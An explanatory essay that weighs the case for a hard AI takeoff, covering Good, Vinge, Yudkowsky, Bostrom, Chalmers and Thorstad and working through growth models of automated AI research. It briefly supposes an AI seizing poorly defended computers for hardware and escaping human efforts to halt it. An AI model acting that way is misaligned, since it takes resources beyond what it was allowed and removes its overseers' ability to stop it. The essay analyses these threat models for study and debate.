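# Hard takeoff: could a self-improving AI suddenly transform the world, and what does the evidence show?

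## What is a hard takeoff, and what is it supposed to do to the world?

A hard takeoff, also called a "fast takeoff" or "foom", is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes to months, too fast for people to respond. The usual explanation for the speed is a feedback loop. An AI system that can do AI research builds a better system, which does the research better, and the cycle continues until it produces a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In many versions, new technology then remakes the physical world almost as quickly. A soft takeoff is the same rise in ability over years or decades, according to LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on a web forum where much of the debate has taken place.

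Nobody has seen a hard takeoff, so the cases for and against it rest on arguments, growth models and measurements of AI systems that have not taken off.

### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth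 century, but no one did. The famous passage gives no timescale for the explosion, and the argument doesn't depend on how fast it happens.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the old rules to stop applying "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and he argued for this by analogy. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments at much higher speed would be as big a step again. Vinge acknowledged that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the event. He used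 "singularity" for the point at which human models of the future stop working, but the word is now used more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity" while describing one long exponential with no decisive tipping point, whereas Vinge had predicted a sudden runaway.

Good and Vinge said little about how a machine would improve itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a mechanism. In a mailing-list message headed *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term "seed AI", and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It uses each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches either the limits of the available hardware or the intelligence needed to create "rapid infrastructure", by which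 he meant nanotechnology. The definition therefore included effects on the physical world from the start. Speed was not always part of the definition of a hard takeoff. An early mailing-list post, *Milestones for GISAI*, defined one as a climb that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until the AI has passed human intelligence by a significant margin.

The term "foom" comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. By then Yudkowsky had given a timescale of weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. He expected the resulting system to quickly make advances that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology, machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly.

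Yudkowsky's argument used the logic of compound interest. If a fixed effort *m* adds to ability *y* at a steady rate, then *y* = *mt*, a straight line. If the ability does the improving, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and the solution is the exponential *e*^(*mt*). Human researchers already improve computers roughly exponentially, so Yudkowsky found it odd to expect the same curve once the computers were doing the research and getting better at it. He argued that this feedback loop should either fizzle out, because improvements stop yielding further improvements, or explode. Moderate growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He declined to predict the trajectory with mathematics, since real life would include too many sudden jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls. Hanson also thought change could be fast, and wrote in the same year that the world economy might come to double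 every week to month. The two disagreed mainly about whether one system would get far ahead of everything else.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured a takeoff from when a machine matches an ordinary adult's intellect to when it reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He classified takeoffs by how long this takes, because the duration determines what people can do about it.

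| Takeoff | Duration | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond actions prepared in advance |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing institutions, with no time to build new ones |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Negotiate treaties, train experts, try one approach after another |

"Hard takeoff" usually covers what Bostrom classed as a fast takeoff and the quicker end of what he classed as a moderate one. Bostrom conceded that nothing this fast and this large has a precedent "outside myth and religion", but still judged a slow takeoff improbable. He reasoned that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the "optimization power" (the amount and quality of design effort going into it) divided by its "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve). Past a point he called the crossover, the system supplies most of the design effort itself,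 so optimization power grows with each success. Bostrom called the formula merely qualitative, and it doesn't establish whether recalcitrance would grow faster than optimization power.

### What "AI improves AI" means in practice

Yudkowsky's seed AI was a program that edited its own source code. Modern AI systems are poorly suited to that. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and software agents, is a network of billions or more adjustable numbers. A training run, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers. Thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months repeatedly adjusting them so that the network gets better at predicting its training text. Further rounds of training then reward good answers and finished tasks.

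Most of the human work happens around that run. Researchers think up changes to the network's design, the data or the training method, test them on small models, and keep the few that help. Engineers write the code that spreads the computation across the chips, and fix it when it breaks. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, describes the same split in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. In the essay, engineering covers the code, the infrastructure and the oversight of training, while research covers choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. Both kinds of work use compute, the hardware and processing time needed for experiments and training runs.

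"AI improves AI" mostly means that the current model does part of the work of building its successor. It writes training code, or proposes an experiment, runs it and reports the result. The improvement takes effect when the successor is ready and takes over this work. The time one full cycle takes is called the generation time, and a takeoff that lasts days needs a generation time far shorter than a training run of several months.

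A system can improve itself more quickly by revising its own instructions, its stored notes or the ordinary software around the model, without changing the billions of numbers inside. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) place nearly all current self-improving systems in a weak class, where systems get better at tasks but the method of improvement stays fixed and the returns diminish. Good's argument depends on the strong class, in which a system improves its own capacity to improve. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached it.

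### One term, several meanings

The loop is called recursive self-improvement, a term people apply to very different things. The economist Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects the wording of 28 publications from Good's paper to June 2026. Most of the other terms in the collection appear only once, but this one caught on. Yudkowsky used it in 2007 for something a purpose-built seed AI does to itself. Bostrom used it for a succession of systems, each designing the next, that might end in radical superintelligence. In an essay, Anthropic reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds "We are not there yet". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the essay, uses the term in two senses in his own newsletter. The "maximalist" sense is the autonomous successor, and the "prosaic" sense is a compounding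 speedup in the productivity of the AI labs.

The prosaic sense is the weakest in Cunningham's collection, but journalists use an even weaker one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to early signs of AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", which could mean only modest help. The same article reported Clark's maximalist forecast of a better than 60% chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028. A reader could easily take evidence of modest help as evidence that a model will train its successor on its own.

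Terms for the speed of a takeoff are also used inconsistently. Cunningham quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who defines "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30% a year, and the economist William Nordhaus, who set the threshold for a singularity at 20%. At 30%, the world economy doubles in a little over two and a half years. Even at the slow end of Hanson's range, it would double every month and grow about 4,000-fold in a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His slow takeoff can therefore include an economy that doubles in a year, which would be unprecedented, and it could fit within Bostrom's moderate class.

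### Three claims of rising strength

Some of the confusion goes away once one asks what is supposed to change.

The mildest claim is that progress in AI itself becomes explosively fast. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 paper that Cunningham excerpts, describe a runaway loop "resulting in extremely fast AI progress". That could happen entirely inside data centers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, makes a slightly stronger claim. It suggests that AI which speeds up research could drive "a century of technological progress over just a few years". That pace would be startling, but it is slower than a hard takeoff.

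A much stronger claim is that the AI would remake the physical world within days or months. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, uses custom-made proteins to assemble a primitive molecular machine, and has that machine build better ones. He wrote that getting from solving protein folding to working nanotechnology would "imaginably" take "on the order of a week". This estimate came from a thought experiment, and no one had timed any of the steps.

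The most extreme claim is that the universe, or reality itself, is transformed. When Vinge wrote of the singularity that "a new reality rules", he was describing the failure of human models, a claim about forecasting rather than physics, though the phrase sounds like the more extreme claim out of context. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has meant it far more literally, describing intelligence spreading from Earth through the matter of the cosmos.

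### The chain of assumptions

To get from a clever program to a world remade in months, four things have to hold.

1. The loop compounds. Each gain in AI ability has to bring the next gain at least as quickly, even though the easy discoveries go first. The philosopher David Thorstad, among others, disputes this.
2. No shortage stops it. Chips, electricity, data and time for experiments must either suffice or grow as fast as the loop demands. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that an AI short of hardware might rent more, or take over poorly defended computers on the internet.
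3. Thought becomes physical power quickly. A superintelligence has to turn designs into working machines, medicines or weapons in days or months, through laboratories and factories that today take years.
4. Nobody can halt it. Developers, governments and rival systems must all fail to stop or slow the process while it runs, or not notice it in time.

Explosive AI progress requires three of the four conditions: the compounding loop, freedom from shortages, and people letting it continue. Transforming the physical world within months requires all four, and transforming the universe also requires some physics that nobody has demonstrated.

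Suppose someone gives each of the four links a 70% chance of holding, an invented figure, provided that the earlier ones have held. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, even though each link was likely to hold. The proviso matters because success at one link can change the odds at the next. A system that had overcome every shortage of chips, for example, would presumably have a better chance with factories too. The other links could still lead to harm if the physical one failed, since an AI might get out of human control without remaking anything.

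Evidence for one part of the hard takeoff argument doesn't necessarily support the rest. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. This is only partial evidence for the compounding loop, because humans were still choosing most of the goals. Even if AI made all design work a thousand times faster, which is far more than this figure shows, other steps could still take years. If a drug needs one year of design and nine years of testing and approval (again, round numbers for illustration), the design would shrink to about nine hours, but the drug would still take about nine years to arrive instead of ten.

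Anyone claiming that it would arrive in months needs evidence that the nine years of trials can be shortened, such as evidence that simulation can replace trials or that a regulator would accept much shorter ones. Merged code is not evidence of either, however much of it there is. Even Anthropic, which has every reason to think highly of its own loop, concedes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". The nine-year figure doesn't prove that trials must stay slow, either. Settling that question requires evidence from biology, laboratory work and law.

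## Do the original arguments for an intelligence explosion hold up?

Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and concluded that an intelligence explosion must follow. That conclusion also depends on the size of each improvement. Suppose the first such machine builds a successor 10% more capable than itself, the successor manages a further 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good expected, but capability levels off about 21% above that of the first machine. Good gave no reason to think that the gains would not shrink from one generation to the next.

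### Chalmers's missing premise

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument so that critics would have to say which premise they reject. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
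2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops capable systems from using their ability to build better ones, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but his official conclusion is much weaker than a prediction of a hard takeoff. A person could accept all four lines and still reject that prediction.

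Premise 3, which produces the explosion, rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. If it holds, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build one that is 10% more intelligent again. Forty-nine such steps multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. They would take about half a century at one step a year, but less than a year at one step a week, so the thesis alone doesn't settle how sudden the rise would be. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

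Chalmers offered little evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person, seems to make a large difference to what gets designed. Turing could design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) criticized this example on two grounds. It comes from the first days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many later rounds. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. I think both criticisms of the example succeed, though the thesis could still be true.

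In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper and regretted that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since the prospects for a full-blown singularity "may turn largely on those issues". He also repeated a parody of the argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a "superteacher" is better at teaching than all existing teachers. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". The most likely flaw is that pupils' brains have limits, so a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. A defender of Good has to show that machine design isn't limited in a similar way.

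Chalmers had two fallback positions. The first was that critics who doubt "intelligence" is a single measurable thing can substitute a narrower ability, such as programming. If better programmers build still better programmers, programming ability explodes, and other abilities rise to the extent that they are correlated with it. That correlation is a separate assumption, which Chalmers left open. The second was that speed could make up for weak returns. A machine that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years would be far beyond people even if its ideas were no deeper than theirs.

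### What human evolution can show

Chalmers supported his first premise by arguing that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This is a reason to expect human-level machines, but it doesn't show what would happen after that.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's commentary pointed out a weakness in the argument even for that purpose. Intelligence might evolve extremely rarely, but anyone who wonders about the odds would still live on a planet where it had evolved. Human existence is therefore poor evidence that the process is easy to repeat. Intelligence that evolved separately, in octopuses for example, is better evidence. Chalmers ultimately relied less on evolution than on the argument that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain in detail.

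Others have used evolution to argue about speed. In *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong reading group's discussion of Bostrom's takeoff chapter, one commenter proposed comparing how much searching evolution did with how quickly intelligence rose. More complex animals have smaller populations and longer generations, so evolution tried fewer variants per million years, yet intelligence probably rose faster. That would suggest that minds get easier to improve as they improve. Another participant replied that the pressure favoring intelligence may also have changed, and it is hard to know by how much. A more serious problem is that early humans did not redesign their own brains, so their history contains no example of the self-improvement loop in dispute.

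### What Bostrom's formula requires

In Bostrom's formula, the rate of improvement equals design effort divided by resistance to improvement. Once a machine does most of its own design work, its effort can be treated as proportional to its intelligence, so doubling its intelligence doubles the effort. Whether improvement then speeds up depends on the resistance.

- If resistance also doubles, the machine gains the same amount each month as before, and intelligence rises in a straight line.
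- If resistance stays the same, the monthly gain doubles. This is exponential growth, which can be fast or slow.
- If resistance halves, the monthly gain quadruples, and the curve heads for infinity at a fixed date.

Bostrom's worked example assumes that resistance to improvement falls. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this example doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Exponential growth is much slower. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years.

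Bostrom gave several reasons why resistance to further improvement might be low. A new human-level system could be given faster hardware or a vast library to read, a simulated brain could be streamlined once it was running, one missing software insight might be holding everything else back, or a system's general reasoning might suddenly become its main source of progress. Thorstad accepts the first few as plausible improvements but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. He regards the last two as restatements of the hope they were meant to support. A participant in the reading group objected to the library example because a machine that reads at enormous speed would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level. This is roughly what happened with language models, whose developers train them on huge collections of text from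 the start.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow.

Thorstad first argues that sustained growth at these rates is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, so it takes strong evidence to make it credible. Fast growth in the past is weak evidence that it will continue, because fast growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model projected the growth of world population forward and got an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* extends the point to the whole history of the planet, in which every recursive process has so far reached some limit. But a limit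 can lie far above human ability, and the Earth's survival is little evidence of where the limit on self-improving AI would be.

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion share the burden of proof. Chalmers asked opponents to specify which obstacle they expect to stop the process, and *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) observes that sceptics also rely on subjective beliefs about technology and the course of history. Someone who starts from population curves will find an explosion less plausible than someone who starts from Chalmers's premises. Thorstad's demand for evidence justifies low confidence in the claim until the evidence arrives, but it does not show that the claim is false.

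**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised agricultural research spending by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Replacing human researchers with machines would not stop this decline, because the remaining problems are harder.

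However, AI could greatly increase the number of researchers. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author who posts as "cdkg", argues that research effort could grow in line with the computing power available to run AI researchers. In the discussion under their post, cdkg imagined copying a talented researcher called Ava. A lab that hires more people eventually runs out of good candidates, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original. A critic answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots, though nobody has run such a company. Thorstad's evidence shows that research gets harder, but this prevents an explosion only if the difficulty rises faster than the research effort. Economists express this comparison as a number called *r*.

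Thorstad expects some steps in AI development to resist being sped up, especially those that involve mining, building factories and supplying power. In his summary he writes that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion, but the arithmetic supports only a slowdown. If nine hours of a ten-hour job shrink to nothing and the last hour can't be shortened, the job still becomes ten times faster. At that rate, ten years of progress would fit into one. A takeoff in days would be impossible, though, if the steps that can't be shortened took months.

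In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) models a similar limit. In his simulation, an agent with intelligence 0.9 picks the best available idea 90% of the time, and an agent with intelligence 0.1 does so 10% of the time. Otherwise they pick at random, and every test takes equally long. If one idea in ten is productive, the first agent chooses a productive idea 91% of the time and the second 19%, so the first advances nearly five times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds nine, the ratio of the two scores. The ceiling depends on the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test, so an agent that invented quicker tests would exceed it. Luuk accepts that the constraint is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

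Computer hardware faces physical and financial constraints. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces dangerous amounts of heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad and Chalmers agree more than they seem to about such limits. Chalmers also thinks that physics forbids endless growth and that feedback loops in nature usually run out of resources. But he considers it unlikely that evolution, which was not aiming for maximum intelligence, happened to stop near it. Physics therefore rules out a literal singularity, in which intelligence becomes infinite, but could still allow machines far more intelligent than people.

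**Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times. Few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues showing that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling rose linearly while computing power grew exponentially. If that pattern is general, even exponential growth in intelligence would require inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

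This is potentially his strongest objection, but it depends on the measuring scale. Chess ratings are built so that a fixed number of extra points multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed amount, so steady growth in rating points is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that any measure of intelligence on which the explosion argument succeeds can be rescaled, for example by taking its logarithm, into one on which it fails. The loop depends on how much each improvement adds to the ability to do AI research, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

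### Did design effort stay constant?

Bostrom gave one historical argument for falling resistance. He asked readers to suppose that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant design effort, which he considered broadly in line with past progress in hardware and software. Resistance would then have to fall as capacity rose. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant.

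In the table, capacity doubles in each period, so it grows by 1 unit, then 2, then 4. Each of the last three columns is based on a different made-up history of effort and gives the effort spent per unit gained, which is what Bostrom meant by resistance.

| Period | Capacity | Effort steady at 100 | Effort 100, 200, 400 | Effort 100, 400, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
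| Second | 2 to 4 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Third | 4 to 8 | 25 | 100 | 400 |

Capacity grows identically in all three histories. Someone who sees only the capacity figures and assumes that research effort was steady will conclude that improvement is getting easier. But if the number of researchers was doubling all along, improvement was not getting easier, and if the number was quadrupling, improvement was getting harder.

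According to Bloom and colleagues, the economists Thorstad relies on, the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom's assumption of constant effort was therefore wrong. Thorstad also concludes that resistance was rising, but this doesn't follow from the eighteenfold figure alone, because Bostrom's formula is based on units gained, not doublings. A doubling in 2014 took eighteen times the effort of one in 1971, but it added far more transistors. With a doubling every two years, capacity would have grown about three-million-fold over the period, and effort per added transistor would have fallen by a factor of more than 100,000.

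Thorstad's conclusion also depends on his point about inputs. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, the gains per period stay level while the effort climbs, so resistance rises. Correcting for effort alone only weakens Bostrom's historical support for an explosion. Correcting for intelligence as well removes that support, but it raises the unsettled question of scale again.

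### How defenders have replied

Thorstad writes that his reasons for doubt place a burden on advocates of an intelligence explosion, and that Chalmers and Bostrom have not met it. He doesn't claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible. On those terms he largely succeeds, because diminishing returns and the weak link between hardware and intelligence leave the claim unproved. His objections refute outright only the version in which growth never ends. They would also rule out a takeoff within days if some slow step in the self-improvement loop proved impossible to shorten.

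Defenders have mostly responded by making weaker claims. *Rebooting the Singularity* separates a strong hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version has better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also defends strong growth with a mathematical model and data on machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more to the sceptics, concluding that the most extreme takeoff scenarios are "highly improbable" but that self-improvement could credibly bring safety-relevant changes in a short time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also finds that growth toward infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

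These concessions matter for the question of a hard takeoff. A model that became much better at hacking over six months could be dangerous without being a superintelligence, and Thorstad's objections to growth across many orders of magnitude would hardly apply to it. Evidence for such a jump is therefore only weak evidence that AI could transform the world in weeks.

### Who accepts the argument now

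For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, how companies would deploy such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

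Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. Yet 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people both named the risk and had such doubts. Of all 25, 11 mentioned computing power as a possible constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good research ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

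Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a PhD student doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas. People at the companies see unreleased systems and have watched earlier objections fail. They also work for firms that benefit from high expectations, and people who already hold those expectations are more likely to take such jobs. Academics face pressure to be skeptical, and one participant said that people who raise these scenarios risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

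The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to talk. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven were chosen because they had published on self-improvement or related subjects. One author devised the categories for analyzing the answers, no second person checked them, and Anthropic's Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. Participants heard a definition of an intelligence explosion that included exponential growth and a process that no longer needs people, but no timescale, so a researcher who accepted it might have had decades in mind. The interviews are also more than a year old. Participants said then that AI systems could handle software tasks of an hour or two, and several said that success on longer tasks would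 change their minds.

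## Would self-improvement speed up or fade out?

As AI systems take over AI research, the growing AI workforce speeds up progress, but new discoveries also become harder to make. Economists and AI researchers weigh these two effects with a simple growth model, and much of the current disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over which numbers to put into it.

### The basic equation

Let *A* be the quality of AI software on some numerical scale. The simplest model of the loop is

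d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

The left-hand side is the speed at which *A* improves, *k* is a constant, and the exponent *p* determines how much a better system helps with the next improvement. Toby Ord works through the cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, though he writes the exponent as *r*, which most of this literature uses for a related number introduced below. Different exponents reproduce the cases of Bostrom's formula. *A* grows linearly at *p* = 0 and exponentially at *p* = 1, and when *p* is above 1 it reaches infinity in a finite time, which is called a mathematical singularity.

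The easiest way to compare the cases is to time each doubling, which takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before. In this table, the first doubling always takes a year.

| Exponent *p* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 4 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 2 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.7 years | 0.5 years | 3.3 years |

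In the bottom row, *A* becomes infinite less than six weeks after it passes the thousandfold mark. In this model, "fading out" means that each doubling takes longer than the last, as in the top two rows, but progress never stops. At *p* = 0.5 the software still gets a thousand times better within a human lifetime, though few people would call that an explosion.

A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy center, considers a loop in which the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence then grows barely faster than a straight line. The post suggests, by analogy with chess, that returns this weak are plausible for machine design, but acknowledges that nobody can be sure.

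### Where the exponent comes from

Nobody can observe *p* directly, so researchers build it up from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ* (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries if *λ* is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if *λ* is 0.5. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, the same researchers improve the technology by the same amount each year, so their percentage gains shrink. If the number of researchers stays constant, growth always slows when *β* is above zero.

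Self-improvement changes *L*, the amount of research labor. Once AI does all the research, *L* equals the computing power available, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, *A*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. That computing power could generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and models in one benchmark of AI research tasks used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as present systems do. A software improvement that halved the computing needed per token would double the number of researchers to 40 million without any new chips.

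Putting *L* = *CA* into Jones's equation, with the number of chips held constant, gives an exponent of 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress therefore accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, because the growing workforce then more than offsets the growing difficulty. Researchers usually express this as the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

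It is unclear how much a huge AI workforce would duplicate its own work. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that loss and repetition increase as a lab adds more agents and computing power, and he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In the model, this corresponds to a low *λ*. Making AI workers think faster, instead of adding more of them, would lead to less duplication, since one fast researcher doesn't repeat anyone else's work.

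### What the historical data say about r

If progress has been steady, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. As an invented example, suppose software efficiency tripled every year while the number of researchers doubled. Then *r* would be ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, and a fully automated loop would accelerate. If the number of researchers had actually tripled too, *r* would be 1 and the loop would not accelerate.

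Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data for three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with self-improvement fading out.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. This is a rough proxy, because discoveries also come from neighboring fields. The estimate of *r* is too high if those fields grew faster than the one being counted, because the count then understates the growth in effort, and too low if they grew more slowly.

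A more worrying bias comes from computing power, which grew enormously over the same years. Some software ideas, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, bring big gains on large training runs but fairly small ones on small runs. An estimate that attributes all of those gains to researchers' ideas will overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, which is what they would have in a software-driven intelligence explosion.

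Other omissions would make the estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates cover the main training run and leave out later rounds of training and the tools that developers build around a model. They also count a more capable AI researcher as several ordinary ones, though a single brilliant researcher might achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could. On balance, the data weakly favor an *r* above 1, and the scale bias could account for much of the margin.

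### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI does all AI research.

1. Averaging the central estimates for the three subfields gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so the exponent *p* is 1.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling takes 76% as long.
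3. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast training efficiency doubles through software improvements alone.
5. Nine doublings, each 76% as long as the last, add up to about 17 months.

By then the software is 512 times as efficient, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips or data, slows progress.

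The same equation reaches infinity at about 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold mark. Infinite growth is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate soon after the tenfold mark, if not before. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few percent a year, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence no matter how many researchers there are.

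The value of *λ* is also odd. In Jones's model it shouldn't exceed 1, because researchers get in each other's way. With a value of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply their discoveries by 2.6. The size of *λ* matters because the speed depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, while *r* depends only on their ratio. If both numbers were half as large, *r* would still be about 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17, which is still very fast. So we can't tell from *r* alone whether an explosion would take one year or three.

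### Why the length of each cycle matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so each gain immediately helps produce the next. But AI systems improve in steps, each taking one generation time.

Ord shows that it makes a large difference whether improvement happens in separate generations or continuously. Suppose each generation adds the square of the current *A*, starting from 1. Then *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, but it remains finite after any number of generations. In the continuous version, *A* becomes infinite in the time a single generation takes.

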